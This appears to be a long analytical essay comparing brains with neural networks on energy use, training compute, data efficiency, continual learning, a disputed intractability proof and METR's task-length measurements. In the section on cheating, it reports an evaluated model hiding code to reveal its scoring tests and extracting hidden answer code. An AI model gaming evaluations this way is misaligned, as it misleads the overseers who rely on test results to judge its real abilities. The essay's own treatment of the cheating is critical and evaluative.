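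The brain avoids this energy use by keeping memory and processing together, but it still uses a lot of energy to signal and to keep its cells ready to signal. *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) reports that about 28% of the brain's energy maintains the resting voltage of neurons and another 10% maintains that of supporting cells. Spikes use 13%, while releasing and recycling chemical signals and moving calcium together use about 1%.

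### Distance from physical limits

Estimates of how close the brain comes to the physical limits vary enormously. Sandberg cites a study in which a network of simple model neurons lost about one bit of information per spike. If the brain also lost one bit per spike, at 10¹¹ spikes per second, and used only Landauer's minimum of 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules for each bit, it would need just 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts, almost 10¹¹ times less than it uses.

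Jacob Cannell argues instead that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the practical limit for a device of its size. His argument starts from the fact that a switch operating at Landauer's minimum fails half the time. A reliable switch needs about 10⁻¹⁹ joules. He treats a wire as a chain of such switches, each a nanometre long, so sending one bit costs 10⁻¹⁹ joules per nanometre. The brain has about 10¹⁸ nanometres of wiring, and if each stretch carries 10 bits per second, signalling takes

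10¹⁸ × 10 × 10⁻¹⁹ = 1 watt.

Cannell then estimates the energy used at synapses. He thinks a synapse needs about 10⁵ charged particles and 10⁻¹⁵ joules to multiply a signal with eight-bit precision. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ signals per second, this adds 0.1 to 1 watt. The total is one or two watts, while the brain uses 10 to 20. He thinks current graphics chips are also within a factor of 10 to 100 of the limits for their designs.

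Critics dispute Cannell's formula for the energy that wires use. Ethernet equipment can send 10 billion bits per second in each direction along 100 metres of copper, using 2 to 5 watts at each end. This works out to 2 to 5 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit per nanometre, at most a twentieth of Cannell's figure. He replies that his formula closely matches the electrical properties of the tiny wires on chips, which seem a fairer comparison with nerve fibres than a thick cable. The match shows that ordinary small wires use about this much energy, but it doesn't show that physics rules out more efficient ones.

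Cannell's estimate of the minimum energy for synapses depends heavily on their precision, because each extra bit requires about four times as many particles. Some measurements he cites suggest an average of about five bits, which would cut the minimum energy by a factor of 64. He expects the saving to be smaller, since the most precise synapses would use most of the energy.

The most serious objection to Cannell's argument is that he takes the brain's wiring and number of operations as given. Even if the brain performs each operation very efficiently, another method might do the same task with far fewer operations. For example, a chip can use a method that needs thousands of sequential steps to recognise a face in a fraction of a second, but neurons are too slow for that. If Cannell is right, engineers can't expect to run the brain's operations on much less power, but they could still find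 a network that needs fewer operations.

### Does digital computing waste its medium?

In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, Chirimuuta (2026) argues that digital computers are inherently less efficient than brains because they make no use of most properties of the material they run on. A digital circuit treats one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1, and uses energy to stop everything else, such as changes in temperature, from affecting the result. She compares this to signalling with an arm, which conveys one bit if it can only be up or down, but five bits if an observer can distinguish 32 angles.

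Brains had to save energy as they evolved, she continues, so they would have come to use every helpful property of living cells, including their chemistry. Any description detailed enough to capture everything the brain does would take far too many resources to run on a chip. She concludes that human-like artificial general intelligence, which she defines to include consciousness and understanding, isn't feasible on digital hardware.

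The argument is strongest against copying the brain in detail, which the assumption doesn't require. Chirimuuta accepts that artificial networks might have an "alien form of information processing" that could count as intelligence. She also acknowledges that someone still needs to estimate how much computation simulating the brain's chemical signals would take.

Digital computers use less energy than the brain on some tasks. In Sandberg's example, a person takes about an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, and a computer takes microseconds. The person's brain uses 72,000 joules in that time, while a 100-watt computer that takes 50 microseconds uses 0.005 joules, about 14 million times less. Sorting suits digital computers unusually well, but the measurements for conversation and bug fixing show that they don't use much more energy than people on those tasks either.

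Chirimuuta cites a comparison between the brain's 17 watts and a computing cluster's 2 megawatts, but like the comparison between a brain and an H100, it doesn't account for how much work the hardware does. The physicist Lawrence Krauss claimed in 2015 that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts. Sandberg replied that this implied about 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, more than most estimates for the brain. He also pointed out that graphics chips could already transcribe speech reasonably well, which is surely more than a hundred-billionth of what a brain does.

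When a task needs little precision, using a continuous voltage can take fewer components and less energy than representing the same quantity in binary. But analogue circuits need more of both as precision rises, and Cannell estimates that digital multiplication becomes more efficient at around eight bits. Many networks work well at or below eight bits, so analogue chips could offer real savings.

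### Brain-inspired chips

In measured comparisons, brain-inspired chips have cut energy use by a factor of about two to more than seventy, depending on the task and what they are compared with. In 2023, Stefano Ambrogio and colleagues at IBM described an analogue chip that stores weights as the electrical conductance of 35 million memory devices and does arithmetic where the weights are stored. It ran speech-recognition networks nearly as accurately as ordinary software and reached up to 12.4 trillion operations per second per watt, about four times the H100's peak.

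Intel's Loihi 2 chip uses digital circuits that communicate through spikes. Steven Abreu and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model with 370 million parameters, adapted for the chip, ran up to three times as fast as conventional language models on a small graphics processor and used half the energy. The model is very small by current standards, so the result may not carry over to larger ones.

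The biggest savings have come from IBM's NorthPole, a digital chip that places memory beside its processing units. In 2023, Dharmendra Modha and colleagues found that it classified 25 times as many images per joule as a graphics chip manufactured with similar technology. A year later, IBM ran a three-billion-parameter language model on 16 NorthPole cards, which together drew 672 watts and produced 28,356 tokens per second, using 0.024 joules per token. IBM reported 73 times the energy efficiency of the graphics chip with the shortest delay per token.

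But graphics chips are inefficient when they have to respond as quickly as possible. With large batches, the Qwen 3 model that uses three billion parameters per token needs about 0.09 joules per token, which reduces NorthPole's advantage to about fourfold. This comparison is rough, because the Qwen model has ten times as many total parameters as the model on NorthPole and was writing much longer answers.

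## The cost of learning a task

The energy figures so far describe networks that somebody has already trained. People have to learn too, and a rough budget for a person is easy to work out. Twenty years is about 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds, so by the age of 20, at Carlsmith's best guess of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a power of 20 watts, a brain has used

6.3 × 10⁸ × 10¹⁵ ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and

6.3 × 10⁸ × 20 ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁰ joules, or 3.5 megawatt-hours (MWh).

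Training a network takes about six FLOP per token for each parameter in use: two to run the network and four to work out how to change the parameters. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, and the model uses 32 billion parameters per token, so the run took about

6 × 3.2 × 10¹⁰ × 1.55 × 10¹³ ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, estimates 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok-3, which the company xAI released in February 2025.

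| Learner | Computation (FLOP) | Multiple of the brain's | Words | Multiple of the person's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person aged 20 | 6 × 10²³ | 1 | 2 × 10⁸ | 1 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | 0.5 | 2 × 10¹¹ | 1,000 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 3 × 10²⁴ | 5 | 1.2 × 10¹³ | 60,000 |
| Grok-3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 730 | unpublished | unknown |

The figure for how many words a person encounters assumes that they hear seven million a year, near the top of the usual estimates for children, and read another 60 million by the age of 20.

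Kimi K2's training computation is within a factor of ten of the brain's, while Grok-3's is far higher. But Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain would put Grok-3 anywhere from 7 to 73,000 times the brain's total. The resulting abilities also differ, since both models can answer more questions about law and medicine than any 20-year-old but neither can drive a car. The models' figures also cover only the final training run, and Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work instead.

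The energy comparison is worse for networks. DeepSeek-V3, which took about as much computation to train as Kimi K2, needed 2.8 million chip-hours on chips that draw up to 700 watts each. At full power, that is about 2,000 MWh, or 560 times what the brain uses in twenty years.

The widest gap between neural networks and humans is in how much data they use to learn. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) notes that developers typically train current language models on trillions of words. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has responded to such comparisons by estimating how much visual data children receive. If the optic nerves carry about two megabytes per second, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received about 10¹⁴ bytes, which is more than the text in Kimi K2's training data. This visual data may help explain how children learn about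 objects and space, but it can't explain much of the gap in language, because blind children learn to talk well and at nearly the usual age.

### Sharing the training cost

Because all the copies of a network share one training run, the cost per copy is

training cost / number of copies + running cost.

Suppose a new model replaces Grok-3 after a year. A brain performs about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP in a working year of 2,000 hours. Spreading the cost of its first twenty years over a 40-year career adds 1.6 × 10²², for a total of 2.3 × 10²² FLOP per working year. If a copy of the model writes 50 tokens a second and uses 100 billion parameters for each, it needs 10¹³ FLOP/s, or about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in the same working hours. The copies then match the person when

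4.6 × 10²⁶ / N + 7 × 10¹⁹ = 2.3 × 10²²,

which gives N ≈ 20,000. About 2,000 copies would be enough to pass the factor-of-ten test. Grok-3's real size is secret, but even if each copy needed ten times as much computation to run, the answer would hardly change.

Large developers pass this threshold easily. In a year, 20,000 copies would write about seven trillion tokens. OpenAI's chief executive said in February 2024 that its models were producing about 100 billion words a day. At that rate, they would write seven trillion tokens in under two months.

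Sharing the cost of training across copies of a network helps only when many of them can use what was learned. If an accounts clerk spends three months finding out which suppliers always send the wrong invoice, a network that replaces the clerk has to learn the same thing, and no other customer will share that cost. Sharing the cost also can't supply data that nobody has collected, which is a problem for rarely recorded languages and a much larger one for robots.

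### What evolution paid for

The other common reply is that people get a head start from evolution, so their twenty years are only the last part of their training. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy estimated that simulating all the computation in our ancestors' nervous systems would take about 10⁴¹ FLOP. That is 10³⁰ FLOP for each of the roughly 10¹¹ people who have ever lived, or about 2,000 times the compute used to train Grok-3.

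I don't think it makes sense to count the full amount against people, though, because evolution passed on very little of what those brains learned. All of it had to fit in the genome, which holds 3.1 billion letters at two bits each, or about 0.8 gigabytes. Chris Rands and colleagues estimated in 2014 that natural selection preserves only about 8% of the genome, or 60 megabytes. Kimi K2's parameters, by comparison, take up about 1,000 gigabytes. Even the whole genome holds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses, so evolution can't have trained the brain by setting its synapses one by one.

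A small genome can still specify behaviors such as a foal's walking within hours of birth, because one rule can set millions of synapses at once. In 2024, Sergey Shuvaev, Anthony Zador and colleagues tested this idea by using a small "genome" network to generate the weights of a much larger artificial network. The larger network performed well on simple image recognition before it had any training of its own.

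Evolution probably supplied a good design for a learner, some built-in circuits and drives that steer children towards useful experience. It can't have supplied reading, algebra or programming, which are too recent. This is fairly encouraging for the training claim, because it suggests that a learner that needs only 200 million words can be described in less than a gigabyte, not counting the cell machinery that reads the genome. But nobody knows how much searching it takes to find such a design, and evolution's search was enormous.

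Charging people for evolution would also mean charging networks for their ancestry. People with evolved brains wrote the training text and designed the networks.

### Learning from a childhood's worth of text

The BabyLM challenge, an annual competition that started in 2023, tests how well networks learn from human amounts of language. Its two standard tracks limit training text to 100 million and 10 million words, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026). A child hears roughly 100 million words by the start of adolescence. The 2026 round adds a track that covers English, Dutch and Chinese.

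According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the competition's rules allow a network to go through its text up to ten times and set no limit on computation. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that only 39% of the first competition's text was of a kind that children plausibly encounter, and the rest came from sources such as Wikipedia.

One of the main tests, BLiMP, gives a network pairs of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", and checks whether it assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, got about 86% right after training on 100 million words and 81% after 10 million, while individual people score about 89%. Winning networks in 2023 had already beaten some models trained on trillions of words. On EWoK, which tests basic knowledge of the physical and social world, GPT-BERT got only 58% after training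 on 100 million words, compared with 50% for guessing and about 95% for people.

These results suggest that a network can learn most of English grammar from roughly as many words as a child hears, but not that it can learn to hold a sensible conversation from them. The EWoK test is partly unfair to the networks, since a child learns that balls roll by watching balls. But a 13-year-old can also read a history book and answer questions about places they have never seen, and no BabyLM network can do this nearly as well.

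The competition may understate what is possible, because its networks are tiny. Training a model with 100 million parameters on 100 million words, repeated ten times, takes about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly a millionth of what a brain uses in twenty years. More computation can replace some data. In 2025, Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues at Stanford studied how well models could do with 200 million tokens and unlimited computation. They estimated that repeating the data, preventing the models from memorising it and combining many large models would match their baseline with about a fifth of the data. This fivefold saving is progress, but the gap in data between Kimi K2 and a 20-year-old is 60,000-fold.

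The winner of the 10-million-word track on language tasks in 2025 learned by filling in hidden words. Its designers, Lukas Edman and Alexander Fraser, improved its training by changing which words it had to fill in as training went on.

### Two hours of Atari

Games allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can count every moment of practice. The Atari 100k benchmark lets a network take 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) puts this at 1.85 hours of play, about what a person needs to become reasonably good. Researchers convert each score with the formula

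(network's score − random score) / (human score − random score),

so that 0% is as good as pressing buttons at random and 100% is as good as the human reference, a professional games tester.

As of July 2025, the best system was EfficientZero V2, which learns to predict what will happen in the game and searches through possible moves before making one. Its reported mean score was 243%, and its median was 129%. By this measure, a network can learn a typical Atari game about as fast as a person.

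Results vary widely between games, which is not visible in the mean. In a comparison in *NASDAQ* (2026), the DreamerV3 system scored 82 points at Boxing, against a human reference of 12.1 in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), or about 680%. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026), the best system scored 1,204 at Alien and 292 at Amidar, against human scores of 7,128 and 1,720, or 15% and 16%. The mean for these three games is 237%.

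The human reference score is also low. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that some systems, given far more practice, average more than 10,000% of that score and still fall far short of the human world records.

A person starts the two hours knowing that ladders are for climbing and that skulls mean danger. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues redrew a simple game so that its objects no longer looked familiar. Without this knowledge to rely on, people took much longer to finish it. The networks start with no knowledge, so they arguably learn more than the person does in those two hours.

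Neural networks can learn some tasks with less computation than a brain would use. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* describes EMERALD, a system that takes 17 hours to learn Breakout on an RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card. At the card's peak of 3.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, this is at most 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while a brain would use 6.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 1.85 hours. But the network uses far more energy, since a 350-watt card uses about 6,000 Wh in 17 hours and a brain uses 37 Wh in 1.85 hours.

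### Learning on the job

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, but it can learn within a session from the text it is given. In 2024, Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model could then translate from English into Kalamang nearly as well as a person who had studied the same materials, though it did less well from Kalamang into English. It could learn from so little data only because it had already learned a great deal about languages in general during training.

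When the session ends, this learning disappears unless the model or its user has saved notes. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) proposes a good test for any system: whether it builds on what it did before or starts over with every prompt. Saved notes let a model build on its past work to some extent, but it has to reread them every time, and a page of notes on a difficult client doesn't hold everything a person would learn from two years of working with that client.

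The obvious alternative is to keep training the model while it works. Computation isn't the obstacle. Suppose an employee reads 30,000 words a day for 250 days, or ten million tokens. Training Kimi K2 on that much text would take

6 × 3.2 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁷ ≈ 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP,

which a brain performs in about half an hour. The obstacle is that training on new material tends to damage what the network already knew, a problem that researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

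In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues trained a model on new facts in the usual way, and its score on a test of general knowledge fell by 89%. With LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added parameters, the score fell by 71%. Their own method stores facts in a large table of memory slots and updates only the slots most specific to the new material. With it, the model learned as many new facts, and the score fell by 11%.

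Other groups have changed what the model trains on. Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite a passage as study notes and then train on them. Without access to the passage, it then answered 47% of questions about it correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the original text. Its accuracy on earlier passages still fell as it trained on new ones. In January 2026, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues reported a method in which a model that can see a worked example teaches a copy of itself that can't. One model trained this way learned several skills in turn without getting worse at the earlier ones.

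Given these results, the forum post *unsolved research problems on the road to agi* overstates the case by listing continual learning and data efficiency among the problems on which language models have made no progress. But the experiments involve a few skills or a few thousand facts, while someone who changes jobs learns thousands of small things over several years, mostly without anyone pointing them out as things to learn. I know of no published test in which a network has done this as well as a person.

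### A claimed proof that learning is intractable

All of this evidence concerns particular methods, and better ones may come along. But van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have a proof that covers every method. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on human behaviour and can use any learning method, including those not yet invented. They conclude that her task is still intractable, meaning that the resources it takes grow impractically fast as situations become more complex.

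They define the task, which they call AI-by-Learning, as follows. A situation s is a string of n bits, and a behaviour b is a string of m bits. For each situation, some set Bₛ of all the possible behaviours B counts as human-like. The engineer can draw as many examples (s, b) as she likes from a distribution D. She has to find a program A, no longer than K bits, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

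The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random, so A only has to beat chance by ε(n), and only with probability δ(n). Both ε and δ may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately made these requirements very weak, so that failing to meet them would mean more.

The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Here every example is a string of n bits with a yes-or-no label, and one of two things is true:

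- some efficient program of at most k bits gets every label right, or
- no program of at most k bits is right with probability more than 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), where δ is now a constant between 0 and 1.

With n = 1,000 and δ = 1/2, the second case allows an advantage of about three in ten billion over guessing. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that deciding which case holds is intractable, even though it sounds easy.

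Now suppose some method M could solve AI-by-Learning quickly. Van Rooij and colleagues use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Give M the labelled examples, treating each string as a situation and each label as a behaviour.
2. Run M many times, and test each program it produces on fresh examples.
3. If the best program clearly beats guessing, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

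If a perfect program exists, M will find one that beats chance at least some of the time. If none exists, no short program can beat chance by enough to notice, so M can't produce one. Either way, the procedure is fast and its answer is almost certainly right. No such procedure can exist, so M can't exist either.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even a single broad capacity such as language. They call such systems decoys. They argue that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because a fast way to make the pieces and join them would also be a fast way to make the whole.

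### Guerzhoy's objection

In step 1, M is supposed to learn human behaviour, but the proof gives it examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which van Rooij and colleagues describe as having "no special connection to human cognition". A method that learned human behaviour well might fail on those examples. The procedure would then give wrong answers, and there would be no contradiction. The proof works only if M can learn from every distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. As Guerzhoy notes in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the appendix to the original paper does assume this, with M learning "regardless of the distribution".

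He shows the flaw by applying the argument to other tasks. Nothing in the mathematics refers to people, so the same argument would prove that no method can learn to classify the standard ImageNet photographs, which networks have done for years. It would even prove that no method can learn whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that human behaviour is so varied that it comes close to an arbitrary distribution. They stress that people can deal with an unlimited range of situations and, with pen and paper, carry out any computation. Guerzhoy answers that nobody has shown that this variety includes anything unlearnable. The known hard cases come from things like cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input. A person who computes one by hand follows a procedure that somebody has probably published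 as code, and a network could learn the procedure from that code.

He also rejects the claim that Dr. Ingenia's perfect data make the result a lower bound on the difficulty of the real problem. Her data make the task easier, but having to succeed on every distribution makes it much harder. Real learners, including children, never face that demand, because each has built-in tendencies that suit some problems and not others. If the theorem ruled out learning human behaviour from examples by any method, it would be hard to explain how children learn it.

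I find the objection convincing. Guerzhoy's rebuttal has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published the original paper, and van Rooij and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) adds an argument from evolution. If no physical process could tractably produce creatures that use language, then either the widely believed conjecture in computer science that P ≠ NP is false, or we exist because of an exponentially unlikely accident. This argument is weaker than Guerzhoy's main objection because Dr. Ingenia has to match a target fixed in advance and evolution did not, so her task could be harder.

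The valid part of the proof shows that no method can efficiently learn every function that is easy to compute, a result already familiar in the 1980s. Anyone who defends the training claim therefore has to rely on specific properties of human tasks and of the networks that learn them. Guerzhoy says that he hasn't proved human behaviour learnable either. The proof doesn't affect the running claim, because van Rooij and colleagues let Dr. Ingenia assume that a suitable program exists and runs efficiently, so that she only has to find it.

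## Long projects and unfamiliar environments

Most of the tasks compared so far take a person between a fraction of a second and a working day, but jobs also include projects that run for months. A network could match people at every step of such a project and still never finish it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, observed that agents often had more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single step, which gives some grounds for this worry. If length is a separate barrier, the assumption could hold for every short task and fail for long projects made up of them.

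### How METR measures the time horizon

An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes in half its attempts, measured by how long skilled humans take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures it. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

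An agent then makes six separate attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which that chance is one half), and β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks. An agent with a 16-hour horizon doesn't need to work for 16 hours, because agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The parts of a long task must also depend on each other. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Debugging a complex system counts as a long task if each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

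### From 30 seconds to 16 hours

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives all but the last of these figures:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours |

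METR added the last figure in May 2026. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024.

Part of the earlier growth may come from the choice of tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. He found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for models than 2-minute tasks, so a slight improvement in a model can raise its time horizon from 2 minutes to 30. Most of the rise from 4 to 40 minutes between GPT-4 and o1 falls within this range, so it probably overstates the progress of those two years. The later rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours doesn't have this problem.

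Another limitation is that METR has few long tasks. A revision in January 2026 raised the number that take people more than eight hours from 14 to 31. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so its limit was difficult to determine, and METR's 95% confidence interval for that limit runs from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein, who works at METR, has warned that these figures are very noisy. METR considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable on this set of tasks.

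Horizons are much shorter at higher reliability. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum comment that relays METR's first results for GPT-5, gives a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The 3 hours in the table come from METR's later, larger set of tasks. For Claude Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon is about 4 hours. Many employers would want a success rate well above 80%, but METR would need many more very short tasks to measure a 99% horizon.

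### When the agent cheats

A model's horizon can also depend on what testers count as success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard tools. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

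| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts them as failures, but it doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The low figure may understate what the model can do, since an agent that steals an answer might also have been able to work it out. The high figure is weak evidence for the assumption, because someone who hires a programmer wants software that works, and a program can pass a test without working.

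In November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an account in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the update adds some tasks that are far longer than the old ones and others that are more open-ended. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse where success depends on judgement.

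Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks METR's measurements are almost useless for judging whether AI will replace workers. A program scores every task, none involves dealing with other people or agents, and few penalize mistakes or require careful use of a scarce resource. He also objects that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people. These are good reasons not to read "16 hours" as two days of an ordinary job. METR accepts much of this, and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judge the whole result. But Witkin's objections don't explain the growth in the length of tasks that models can complete, because METR tested successive models on largely the same tasks.

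### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple reason why length might matter in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose a long task consists of many small ones, and failing at any of them ruins the whole. If the chance of failure is the same in every hour of human work, then

p(t) = (1/2)^(t/h),

where h is the agent's half-life, which is also its 50% time horizon. An agent with a half-life of two hours succeeds at 71% of one-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks. It would finish a 40-hour project about once in a million attempts. To have an even chance of finishing a year's work of 2,000 hours, an agent could afford a failure rate of only about 0.035% per hour.

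Ord found that this curve fitted METR's 2025 data reasonably well, even though it has only one adjustable parameter and METR's curve has two. It also predicts that the 80% horizon is always 0.32 times the 50% horizon, so both should grow at the same rate, which they had done almost exactly.

The choice of curve makes little difference near the middle of the data but a very large difference for long projects. The next table applies three curves to GPT-5's original horizon of 137 minutes. The Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how machine parts wear out, is (1/2)^((t/h)^k). When k is below 1, the chance of failure per hour falls as the task goes on. The table uses k = 0.67 so that the curve matches METR's 80% figure.

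| Curve | 25 minutes | 137 minutes | 16 hours | 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 88% | 50% | 0.8% | 1 in 190,000 |
| Weibull | 80% | 50% | 8% | 0.9% |
| METR's logistic | 80% | 50% | 17% | 9% |

METR reads the figure of 80% at 25 minutes off its own logistic curve, so it can't be used to test which curve is right. Repeated attempts at the same task are better evidence. If failures were random, GPT-5 would succeed about half the time at every task close to its horizon, and would succeed in all six of six attempts at only about one task in 64. But on METR's tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third and failed every time at another third. Its failures therefore depended much more on the task than on chance during the attempt.

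OpenAI's records of its own research work support the same conclusion. If agents failed at a constant rate throughout a task, doubling its length would square their chance of success. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents working alone in October 2026 completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Squaring this gives 21% for tasks of four to eight hours, but the agents completed 35%. In March they completed 23% of the shorter tasks and 13% of the longer ones, compared with the 5% that squaring predicts for the longer tasks.

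A 50% success rate can come from a mixture of tasks that an agent always completes and tasks that it never completes, even if length makes no difference. Longer tasks are also usually harder in other ways, because they include steps that need more knowledge or ingenuity. METR's data therefore can't show how much of the fall in success on longer tasks comes from length itself.

### How people do on long tasks

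People fail at long tasks too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post that reanalyses METR's data, fits a logistic curve to attempts by the people METR paid. The curve implies that they have a 22% chance of success on a 16-hour task and about a 3% chance on a month-long task, though a month is far longer than anything METR timed.

By this standard, GPT-5 was more reliable than METR's testers on tasks of up to 4.5 hours and less reliable on longer ones. At 4.5 hours, both succeeded about 37% of the time. If Claude Mythos Preview succeeds at half of all 16-hour tasks, it is more than twice as reliable as the testers at that length.

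METR puts little weight on these human success rates, because the people had weak incentives to keep going on long tasks. They were also unfamiliar with the projects, like a new hire or a freelance contractor, and someone who had worked on the same code for years would do better. The forum post also considers human success rates of 50% and 80% at 16 hours. At 80%, people would still be well ahead of Mythos Preview's 50%. Even so, a system that matches human capability need not succeed at every month-long project, since people don't.

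### Recovering from mistakes

An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can work for much longer before failing than one that doesn't. Suppose an agent makes a potentially fatal mistake in 10% of hours. If it never notices, its half-life (the time by which it has a 50% chance of having failed) is 6.6 hours. If it catches and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, it still makes as many mistakes, but its failure rate drops to 1% per hour and its half-life rises to 69 hours.

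Two experiments from 2025 come closer than METR's to isolating the effect of task length. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, and told them at every turn which numbers to look up and add to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, but accuracy still fell as the run went on, and it fell further when the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns. Larger models had the same weakness. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

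In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, it takes at least 1,048,575 moves. A model that got one move in a thousand wrong would have a chance of about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶ of finishing without an error. Meyerson and colleagues made a separate request to a small model for each move, showed it only what that move required, and repeated the request until one answer led the others by a set number of votes. This system completed the 20-disc puzzle without an error.

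Voting can reduce errors by much more than it increases computation. If a model makes independent errors in 1% of steps, a majority of three answers is wrong in about 0.03% of them. This makes the error rate about 33 times lower for three times the computation, an increase well within the assumption's factor of ten. But this works only if the errors are independent, and GPT-5 fails some tasks every time, which suggests that they often aren't. The Towers of Hanoi also come with a known procedure that divides the work into a million equally easy steps, whereas nobody can divide up a lawsuit like that in advance.

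### Memory and a simulated vending machine

A person who works on something for a year remembers at least the gist of the first month. To keep track of its project, an agent has only the text in its context window (the amount the model can read at once) and any notes it has saved. An agent that reads and writes 50 tokens a second processes 180,000 an hour and fills a window of a million tokens in less than six hours. After that, adding new text requires choosing what to remove.

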